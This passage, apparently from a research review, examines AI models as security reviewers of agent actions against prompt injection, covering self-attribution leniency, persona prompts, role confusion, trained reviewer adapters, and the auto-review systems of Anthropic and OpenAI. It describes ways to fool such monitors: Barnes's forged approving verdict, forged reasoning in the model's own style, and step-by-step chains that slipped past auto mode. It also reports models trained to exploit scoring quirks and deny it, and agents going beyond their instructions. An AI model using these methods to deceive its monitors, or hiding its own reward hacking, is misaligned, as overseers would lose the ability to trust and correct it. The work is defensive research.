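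Khullar and colleagues suspect that models somehow recognise their own output. The familiarity explanation for self-preference would also fit, since a patch that is predictable to one model may be less predictable to another. Neither explanation covers every case, because the models showed a clear bias on the phishing actions even though they hadn't chosen them. Off-policy tests can therefore reveal some of the bias, but a good result doesn't rule it out.

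Injection benchmarks can have the same problem. If a tester inserts a prepared malicious command into an agent's history, the reviewer is judging a command it didn't write. To measure leniency properly, the tester must hijack the agent with a payload and then question the same model about what it did.

Khullar and colleagues' comparisons between models also suggest that shared weights aren't the main cause of the leniency. In new conversations, models rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches. They gave their own patches higher ratings when the patches appeared in their own turns. This supports the view that a reviewer's independence depends on its context, at least for leniency.

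### How far the results extend

The size of the bias varies widely between tasks. In the 2025 version of the study, models raised the ratings of their own answers to open-ended questions in 34% of cases, lowered them in 16% and left them unchanged in half. The results for essays are harder to interpret. According to the main text of the 2026 paper, models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared to be their own, but a ranking in the appendix lists seven of the ten models as more critical of such essays.

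Some of the computer-use results may also overstate how lenient models are toward their own actions. Khullar and colleagues left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or replaced that action with a safer one. A developer might count some of those cases as successful reviews.

All the tests used simple prompts and short tasks, usually with one action followed by one rating. A working agent may take dozens of steps before it is asked the reviewer's question, and its software may replace the earlier steps with a summary to save space. Khullar and colleagues tested neither situation. The bias could grow as the agent adds more text in support of its plan, or shrink as the original action becomes less recognisable. In some of their tests, the bias weakened when the model reasoned for longer. They think the longer reasoning may have made the action seem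 less like the model's own.

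## Does being told to play a reviewer change the judgement?

A developer who keeps the security review inside the agent's conversation can still choose how to word the request, and a common choice is to give the model a persona, such as an experienced security reviewer. Telling a model who wrote an action made little difference to its risk ratings, but a persona could have a different effect because it describes the judge instead of the action.

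A persona might only make the reviewer warier, which amounts to lowering its threshold, the suspicion score above which it flags a text. Or it might improve *discrimination*, which means that the scores of attacks and harmless text move further apart, so the reviewer can catch more attacks without raising more false alarms. Psychologists measure discrimination with a quantity called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

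*d*′ = *z*(share of attacks flagged) − *z*(share of harmless texts flagged).

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. A reviewer that flags attacks and harmless texts equally often has a *d*′ of 0, and one that flags 84% of attacks and 16% of harmless texts has a *d*′ of about 2. The formula assumes the scores for attacks and for harmless texts follow bell curves of the same width, so *d*′ is only a rough guide.

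A detector can appear good at recognizing injections when it just has a low threshold for flagging text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without any model, which produced tool results known to be harmless. At its normal threshold, PIGuard, a small trained detector, flagged 29.5% of these results, including a message confirming a new password. That was enough to stop 60% of the tasks. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught only 2.1% of the injections.

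Liu also tested two small general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, without a persona. Each saw the user's request and one tool result, and had to say whether the result was trying to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. With false alarms held at 1%, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks, so even small models can detect many injections when asked a plain question. On a third benchmark, BIPIA, they caught only 15% and 8%. Some of BIPIA's injections change how the assistant answers the user, for example by reversing the text, rather than asking for a separate action. Liu's question fits some kinds of attack better than others, and a persona wouldn't necessarily fix that.

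### Expert personas and accuracy

Most research on personas tests whether they help models answer questions correctly. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit, according to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). Other early studies reported gains, but many were poorly controlled. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some had no comparison without a persona.

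Luz de Araujo and colleagues then ran their own test on nine open models, using 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. All 21,575 questions had answers that software could check. For a persona *p* and a task *T*, they measured

advantage(*p*, *T*) = accuracy with *p* − accuracy with no persona.

The expert personas were one-line statements that the model was an expert in the subject. Depending on the model and how specialised the expert was, these personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B with a moderately specialised persona, which did better on 37% of tasks and worse on none. With a very narrow specialist persona, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

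Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more than expertise. When the researchers gave models one of twelve names or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by up to almost 30 percentage points. That figure isn't typical, because it comes from the worst irrelevant persona on the worst task. But even the smallest task had 200 questions, so a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who gives a reviewer a name and a backstory may therefore be changing its accuracy for reasons unrelated to security.

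Hu and colleagues found more harm from personas when they tested twelve of them on six models. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a Mistral model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice when it had no persona. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one. The researchers suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

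The two studies disagree less than their titles imply. Both found effects of a few points in most cases. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used short personas matched to the subject, while Hu and colleagues found that longer personas reduced performance more. Neither study gives much reason to expect that the words "security expert" will add knowledge the model doesn't already use.

Personas did improve other things in the study by Hu and colleagues, particularly writing, formatting and extracting information. A language model scored those answers, and Hu and colleagues say the science persona added no facts but produced a more structured answer of the kind the judge expected. A security persona could likewise make a review's verdict read more like a professional audit without making it more accurate, and a person might then trust it more.

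The most relevant result is for a persona called "Safety Monitor", which raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A shorter version raised it by about half as much. This is a large effect for a few sentences of prompt, but a refusal rate measured only on attacks can't show whether the model became better at telling attacks from harmless requests or more willing to refuse in general. By the formula for *d*′, a measure of how well the model tells the two apart, a greater willingness to refuse would explain the whole gain if, for example, refusals of harmless requests had also risen from 5% to about 12%.

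The persona also didn't increase refusals in models that had lost their safety training. Two of the six models had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, in training that contained no safety examples, and they refused 0% of the attacks with or without the persona. In these two models, an expert persona matched to the task did no better than a random one, so any gain in reasoning probably came from having more text in the prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that a model's training has left in place. A reviewer persona may therefore strengthen a model's existing ability to detect injections, but it can't create that ability.

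### A prompt that names a security expert

The persona with the longest record in security is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk known for his pessimism. Stuart_Armstrong and rgorman (2022) proposed it in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* within a week of ChatGPT's release, when people were already posting ways around its safeguards. They tell a model that it is Yudkowsky and has a strong security mindset, warn it that malicious hackers wrote some of the messages it will see, and ask it whether to let the next one through to a chatbot.

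They wanted a "fully separate" model to do this job instead of the chatbot in the middle of its own conversation. The prompt blocked all the jailbreaks in their early tests, but they put the chance that someone would break it within a week at 95%. They put the chance that some variant would still be useful for systems short of superintelligence at 70%.

In the comments, readers found ways past the check. Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, exploited the persona given to ChatGPT. She wrote a message that imitated the end of the prompt and then supplied an approving verdict in Yudkowsky's voice, and ChatGPT went along with it. When rgorman pointed out that this message didn't lead the chatbot to do anything dangerous, Barnes wrote another that passed the check and also got a model to produce harmful text.

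It also rejected a lot of ordinary requests. One reader tried four harmless ones, including a retelling of *Beowulf* as a television theme song, and it rejected them all. Barnes argued that OpenAI could have got the same caution by changing the threshold on its existing filter. Another reader replied that this was true only if the two filters differed only in strictness. Nobody in the discussion had the error rates needed to settle the question.

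Zhong and colleagues later tested an adapted version on prompt injection, as a baseline for their attention-based detector, Rennervate. They used 5,000 texts with injections and 5,000 without. Their version keeps the persona and the hackers, but adds that a text is unsafe if it contains instructions and safe if it doesn't. The *d*′ values in the table are calculated from the published error rates, and the ranges cover the five models the injections targeted.

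| Detector | Injections missed | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, GPT-3.5 | 24.1% | 7.1% | 2.2 |
| Persona prompt, DeepSeek-V2.5 | 35.9% | 1.8% | 2.5 |
| Persona prompt plus request and response, GPT-3.5 | 16.8–23.7% | 6.5–18.1% | 1.9–2.2 |
| Persona prompt plus request and response, DeepSeek-V2.5 | 12.6–23.8% | 0.4–4.3% | 2.9–3.4 |
| Prompt-Guard (trained classifier) | 1.2% | 69.9% | 1.7 |
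| ProtectAI v2 (trained classifier) | 46.5% | 2.5% | 2.0 |

GPT-3.5 missed fewer injections than DeepSeek with the same prompt, but it also raised four times as many false alarms. By the same formula, GPT-3.5 would have missed about 47% of the injections at DeepSeek's false-alarm rate. Its lower miss rate therefore reflects a lower threshold for flagging text, not better detection. Prompt-Guard is the extreme case, since it caught nearly every injection but also flagged most harmless texts.

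Showing the reviewer more material made more difference to DeepSeek. The prompts in the third and fourth rows kept the persona but added the user's request and the target model's response, and asked whether the response had carried out unrelated instructions. DeepSeek's discrimination improved clearly, while GPT-3.5's didn't. The extra material and the narrower question may both have helped.

None of these detectors was tested with the same question but no persona, so the table can't show what the persona contributes. The general models in Liu's test had no persona and reached a *d*′ of 2.4 to 3.1 on the agent benchmarks. The attacks were different, so this doesn't prove that leaving out the persona is better, but it does show that a model can do about as well without one. Zhong and colleagues also used simple injections, such as a request to name the first month of the year, and showed the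 reviewer each one in a new conversation.

Li, Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3 and Mistral the same persona and had them classify harmless prompts. When the prompts contained words common in attacks, the false alarm rate roughly tripled, from 2.2% to 7.1% for Llama 3 and from 0.9% to 2.7% for Mistral. The higher rates are based on 113 prompts, of which Llama 3 flagged eight and Mistral three. With the persona, both models were much less sensitive to such words than some purpose-built detectors, including Lakera's. But these results cover only harmless prompts, so a model that approved almost everything would score just as well.

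### How a model identifies the speaker

"Role" can mean a persona, such as a security reviewer, or the label that marks each speaker's text. A reviewer persona depends on these labels, because the model has to treat the request for a review as an instruction from the developer or user, and the web page under review as data.

Ye and colleagues tested whether models keep track of this, using linear probes like those that detect traces of an injection. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different labels. Because the words were identical, a probe could learn only what the label did to the model's activations. For activations *h* at a given token, it estimates the probability of each role *r* as

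P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are learned weights for that role and the sum runs over all the roles. The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations, which the probes had never seen.

In a short conversation about gardening, the probe gave gpt-oss-20b's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was still 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside a user label. Apparently, the model identified the reasoning by its style, and the label around it had almost no effect.

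The same thing happened with text that users had written. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool labels, where an agent would encounter a payload. Across four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool text. Ye and colleagues use the term *role confusion* for a model treating text as coming from the speaker it sounds like, regardless of its label.

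To test whether the confusion affects behaviour, the researchers hid one fixed command in web pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates explicitly attributed the command to the user, and others copied the message headings of other chatbots. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored it as most like user text. Among templates that attributed the command to the same speaker, each 10-point rise in the probability of user text multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, so the link does not arise only because templates that name the user are better attacks for some other reason.

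Forged reasoning gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers could change its style without changing the argument. In attacks on chatbots, forgeries written in the model's own reasoning style succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after another model rephrased them in a neutral style. Absurd justifications, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe rated the forgeries as more typical of reasoning (79%) than the model's real reasoning (68%).

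This suggests that an attacker could exploit an in-context reviewer by writing a finished security review, in the style of the model's own reasoning, that concludes the next action is safe. If the model mistakes that text for its own reasoning, it may conclude that it has already done the check. Barnes's attack on the 2022 persona similarly supplied the reviewer's answer before the reviewer gave one. Ye and colleagues didn't test a payload written for a reviewer, but their results with absurd arguments suggest that the forged review wouldn't need to be convincing.

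Reviewers in actual use have the same problem. In 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that code had hijacked the coding agents assigned to review its security.

### A reviewer instruction that arrives late

An experiment by Ye and colleagues casts doubt on whether putting the reviewer's instruction in a system message would give it more authority. They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with its correct label, 100 tokens after the start. The probe gave the inserted prompt only about a 5% probability of being system text, similar to the unlabelled text just before it. Unlabelled text at the very beginning scored close to 100%, so the model seems to recognise system text mainly by its position.

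This perception also helps predict which instruction the model will follow. In 160 prompts where the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, the researchers compared how strongly the model's activations resembled system text and user text. This comparison had an AUROC of 0.74 for predicting whether the model would follow the user's instruction, compared with only 0.59 for prompt length.

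Ye and colleagues didn't insert a reviewer instruction, so applying their results to one is an inference. An agent usually receives a reviewer instruction thousands of tokens into a conversation. Even with a system label, the instruction probably won't register as system text, and it may register as user text because it sounds like a request. But a payload written like a request also registers as user text, even inside a tool result. The instruction and the payload would then differ less in authority than their labels suggest, and the payload might already have shaped the agent's plan.

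However, an instruction can work without registering as system text. The reminders that Dong and colleagues added after each tool result reduced attacks on the same model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe measures whom the model takes the speaker to be, which is only one factor in whether it obeys. The position test also covered only one model with its default system prompt, and Ye and colleagues warn that training on system prompts differs greatly between models. A late reviewer instruction can therefore change what a model does, but a developer shouldn't count on the system label to make the model follow it over the payload.

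A persona also doesn't fix a model's confusion about who wrote the page. Ye and colleagues argue that today's models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, not by identifying where text comes from. If so, a security persona may make a model look harder for those attacks. That would explain how a model given the role could catch many standard payloads and still miss one that sounds like the user. It would also explain the false alarms, since a model that can't tell who is speaking has to be suspicious of legitimate requests too.

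### A reviewer with its own trained weights

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights as well as its prompt, training a second persona whose only job is to review honestly what the first one wrote. This persona consists of a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers the user. Software then adds a special token and a request for a review and switches the adapter on, and the model writes an assessment ending in "pass" or "fail". The user never sees the review, and software deletes it before the conversation continues.

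To produce training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause misconduct such as flattery or invented statistics. The target model answered, and Claude wrote the review that an honest model should have given. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, Claude could compare the two sets of instructions. The collection had 28,321 examples on 11 kinds of misconduct, from six models.

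The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had taught about fictional quirks in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. They had trained it to exploit those quirks and never admit doing so. Half of the answers under review exploited a quirk and the rest did not.

| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | *d*′ |
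|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model, review prompt only | 0% | 100% | none |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 2.0 |
| Adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 3.5 |
| Adapter on for the whole text, trained on the corrupted model's answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 3.5 |
| Adapter on only after the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 2.1 |
| Adapter on only after the answer, trained on the corrupted model's answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 2.6 |

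The review prompts in the first row included the ones the adapter used. Some were written in the model's own voice and said that its personality had changed and it was now free to be honest. Others said the model was under investigation. Neither kind produced any admissions. The ordinary Llama model had no reason to hide anything, but it had no information about the quirks and could only go by what looked odd in the answers. The adapter caught twice as many exploits as the ordinary model and wrongly failed only 3 percentage points more of the clean answers, so it was better at telling the two apart and not just more cautious.

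The reviews often named the quirk correctly. One explained that the model had added a country's population because its scoring system favoured such details. The adapter's training examples from the ordinary model contained no quirks, so the knowledge must have come from the corrupted model's weights. In this case, a reviewer that shared the author's weights had an advantage over one that didn't, but only after training led it to use that knowledge.

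The last two rows are closer to in-context review. When the adapter is on for the whole text, the model reprocesses the conversation with changed weights, so the reviewer forms its own representation of the answer. When the adapter is on only after the answer, the reviewer has to work from the representations the corrupted model already computed, as an in-context reviewer does. Reusing them saves computation, but average accuracy on exploits and clean answers fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. Dietz and colleagues had expected access to the original representations to make the reports more accurate. They trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four review prompts, so the smaller differences in the table may not replicate.

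These results don't show how often a hijacked agent would confess. The corrupted model concealed its conduct because researchers had trained concealment into its weights and kept testing until it denied everything. An injection changes only the text a model reads. A hijacked agent normally hasn't been trained to deny what it did, and it sometimes describes the payload without being asked, so 0% is far too pessimistic an estimate for an in-context reviewer. The 96.6% doesn't apply either, because the adapter's great advantage was access to knowledge that existed only in the weights, whereas an outside reviewer can read the evidence of an injection in the text. An attacker can also write text aimed at the reviewer, while nobody in this test was trying to manipulate the adapter. The nearest equivalent for injections is training an agent to reflect on each step, which did reduce attacks.

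A trained reviewer can also be confidently wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a related method called Introspection Adapters. One adapter learns from many altered models, then gets a new model to describe its own hidden behaviour. They applied it to seven versions of Qwen3 14B, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. Its success ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where it failed, it reported nonexistent behaviours more than 95% of the time. They also trained a separate adapter for each model. These adapters found all seven behaviours and made about half as many false reports, but they needed the data that had produced each behaviour. A developer has no such data for an injection attack that nobody has seen yet.

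## What does separating the reviewer's context or model add?

If the conversation compromises a reviewer working inside it, the obvious remedy is to move the review outside it. The simplest way is to open a new conversation with the same model. Developers can also use another company's model, or withhold from the reviewer any text that an attacker could have written. Few experiments change only one of these at a time, and the most detailed comparison covered ordinary mistakes, not injections.

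### A new conversation with the same model

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work, split evenly among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece (150 in total), such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Claude then reviewed each piece for errors, either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new one that contained only the finished piece.

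Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of a reviewer's findings that match planted errors, with *recall*, the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate.

The first version of the study reported a clear advantage for the new conversation. In October 2026, Song published a reanalysis that excluded one of the three same-conversation runs. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's own output. The excluded run also had the lowest score of the three. Without it, F1 was 28.6% in the new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, which is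 not a significant difference (p = 0.26).

The table gives the averages, along with results from the October paper for reviews by other companies' models. Song averaged F1 over individual reviews, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Reviewer and what it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, original conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
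| Claude, new conversation, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, new conversation, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

Moving Claude to a new conversation cut its false alarms a little but didn't help it find more errors, and the errors it found were much the same. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of findings they shared by the number of distinct findings across both. The overlap between Claude's reviews in the original and new conversations was 60%, about the same as between two reviews in the same kind of conversation (52 to 62%).

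Asking twice in the original conversation was worse than asking once in a new one, and the difference was significant. The second request told Claude to focus on points it hadn't raised before, and Claude produced more false alarms. A developer who repeats the security question until the agent finds something may also get more false alarms.

These results are weak evidence about a hijacked agent, because none of the conversations contained an injection whose influence a new conversation could remove. The errors also came from separate sessions, so in the original conversation Claude wasn't judging mistakes it had made while doing the work. Prepared examples like these tend to hide self-attribution bias, which may be why Song found so little benefit when Khullar and colleagues found a large one. The new conversation in the main comparison also left out the user's original request, so the comparison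 changed two things at once. Claude scored lower when Song put the request back, but the difference wasn't significant. A security reviewer needs the request to know what the user wanted.

### A different model

The October paper also compared using the same model for a second review with using a different one. Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). Each review used the same prompt in a new conversation. The first Claude review had found 56 errors, so the second added only 8, while GPT-5.4 added 29.

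The two models still missed many of the same errors. From Song's counts, GPT-5.4 missed 38% of the errors Claude found and 69% of those Claude missed. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found to only 58.0%.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer. On the pieces where every review ran properly, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model from Claude, did no better than Claude had done in its own conversation. Claude wrote everything in this study, so separating the two explanations would require having GPT-5.4 write some of the work and testing whether Claude then became the more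 useful second reviewer.

The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. The work was in Korean, and the scoring program matched each finding to an error partly by Korean keywords. In the run behind the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

A reviewer from another company can also raise false alarms. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in their training, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature in Claude's work did not exist. A security reviewer with the same gaps might block a harmless command because its training didn't cover the program being run.

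In a small test, Song also had three models from different families audit two C libraries, with each model taking the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and a software architect. The findings overlapped by an average of 23% when only the perspective changed, and by 15% when only the model changed. So the assigned role seems to affect what a model reports, though less than the choice of model does. Nobody checked whether the findings were real vulnerabilities, and Song doesn't report how much the findings would differ between repeated audits with the same model and perspective.

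### Errors that models share

Other research suggests that overlapping misses are normal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set of results, from 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

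Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who pairs the two best models may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others, and found that a grader tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

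*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this limits voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer. Instead of taking a majority vote, a security system can block an action whenever any reviewer flags it. That would make use of correct answers that a majority would outvote, but any one reviewer's false alarm would also block an action.

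These tests measured knowledge, and two models that give the same wrong answer about law won't necessarily be vulnerable to the same payload. But payloads do carry over between models. In the attacks on judge models, strings that researchers had built on a small Llama model also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 most of the time.

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, a method for critical systems, separate programmers write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming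 missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases.

Each version was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed at once on about 127 of the million cases. This actually happened on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many. Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but this fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

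Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that extra versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Like Song's data, the experiment implies that a developer who multiplies two AI reviewers' miss rates together will overestimate how safe the pair is.

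### Withholding what the attacker wrote

An injection can still manipulate a reviewer that reads it, even if the reviewer runs in a new conversation and uses another company's model. That is why auto mode, the automated approval system in Claude Code, shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

Anthropic first tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool outputs as well, but the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's account to influence the verdict. With only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This comparison is the most direct evidence available on what a reviewer should see, but Anthropic gives no figures for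 the alternatives, and the cases involved overeager agents, not hijacked ones.

The finished reviewer's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. The synthetic leaks are closer to what a hijacked agent would do, but they don't measure how the reviewer would handle an attacker who chose a leak to suit the user's request.

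Filtering hides where the agent got its information, and it also depends on correctly identifying the user. When one agent delegates part of a job to another, its instructions reach the second agent as a user message, so any that a payload had prompted would look like the user's own wishes. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, while the software can still identify it as an agent's choice. It reviews the second agent's actions again before the results go back.

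Some actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can inspect the changes later through version control. The insecure patches in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues were edits of this kind, so auto mode's reviewer might never have checked them.

### Auto mode under test

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from tests by Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

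Anthropic achieved this mainly by telling the reviewer more about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Ordinary software can look up such facts, so the reviewer regains some of the context that filtering removes without reading a web page or file that an attacker may have written.

In the study with 1,053 paid testers, the reviewer's block rate stayed at about 89% regardless of session length, while people's fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

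The headline result on prompt injection is less informative, because the models resisted almost every attack without the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts.

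In the same test, attacks on a more vulnerable agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's Codex gave it full access to the computer. With Auto-review on, the rate was 5.83%, so a little under a third of the working attacks still got through. This is only a rough guide to the reviewer's conditional miss rate, because Auto-review also confines the agent to a restricted workspace and checks only its requests to go outside. The attackers also tuned their payloads against an older Claude model rather than against Codex or its reviewer, and a new version of Auto-review has since come out.

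OpenAI reports better results from its own tests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer stopped 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. It stopped 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included. They say the reviewer passed most of the remaining cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. However, human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

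Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's reads tool outputs, and according to OpenAI's documentation it can also run read-only checks. It can use these to find out where a value came from, but an attacker can place text where the reviewer will read it. The companies tested different agents against different attacks, so their results don't show which design is safer.

Withholding the payload from a reviewer can't help it catch a harmful action that looks routine. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code past auto mode in about 80% of attempts through a chain of individually plausible steps. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never mistook the attacker's text for instructions. It is still the kind of failure to expect from a reviewer that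 doesn't see the payload.

A payload can also influence which commands the agent runs and how it divides the work into steps, so the reviewer judges a record that the attacker has partly designed.

### Showing the reviewer labelled excerpts

A reviewer can't judge some actions without seeing the retrieved text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the agent proposes a payment to an account it has never used before. A reviewer that sees only the request and the payment can't tell whether the account number came from the real bill or from an instruction an attacker added to the file.

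*Agent-Sentry* gives its reviewer the user's request, the proposed action, the last few tool calls, the stated source of each value, and a short excerpt of any untrusted text that supplied part of the action. It tells the reviewer to treat any command or claim of authority inside the excerpts as a sign of an attack. For example, the reviewer should approve a payment if the account number comes from the ordinary contents of a bill, but block it if the number comes from a sentence giving orders.

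The researchers tested this on recorded runs of seven agents, including 2,081 runs in which an injection succeeded. They counted only successful attacks, so the results directly give the miss rate for those attacks.

| Reviewer used alone | Successful attacks missed | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B, tuned prompt | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, untuned prompt | 24.5% | 18.0% |
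| Qwen 2.5 7B, untuned prompt | 18.4% | 29.5% |

Even the untuned reviewers caught most of the attacks that had succeeded against an agent. With the tuned prompt, Qwen 3.5 made far fewer errors of both kinds, which works out to a rise in *d*′ from 1.6 to 3.7. Tuning therefore made it better at telling attacks from harmless content, not just more likely to flag things. The researchers mention Qwen 3.5 as one of the models that drove the agents, which suggests that a model reviewing in a new conversation can catch many of the attacks that succeed against it as an agent. They did not ask the agents the same question in their original conversations, so the results don't show how much of this success came from the separation.

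The payloads weren't aimed at the reviewer either. The researchers caution that the best result doesn't prove a model can do this job in general, and they call relying on a model alone brittle. In their full system, ordinary software makes about 97% of the decisions, based on where each value came from and whether the agent has used it legitimately before, and the model reviews the rest. This combination missed 3.2% of successful attacks and blocked 3.6% of harmless runs. On the original tasks from two public benchmarks, which the system hadn't seen during training, it missed 9.1% and blocked 35.6%. In those tasks, details such as account numbers often appear only in the files the agent reads, so legitimate values look much like injected ones.

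Two weaknesses remain. A forged invoice that looks exactly like a real one contains no suspicious command, so the reviewer may well approve it. The system also relies on the agent to report where it got each value, and the payload may have hijacked that agent. Software catches some false reports by comparing them with the retrieved text, but it may miss others.

### Keeping the payload away from the planner

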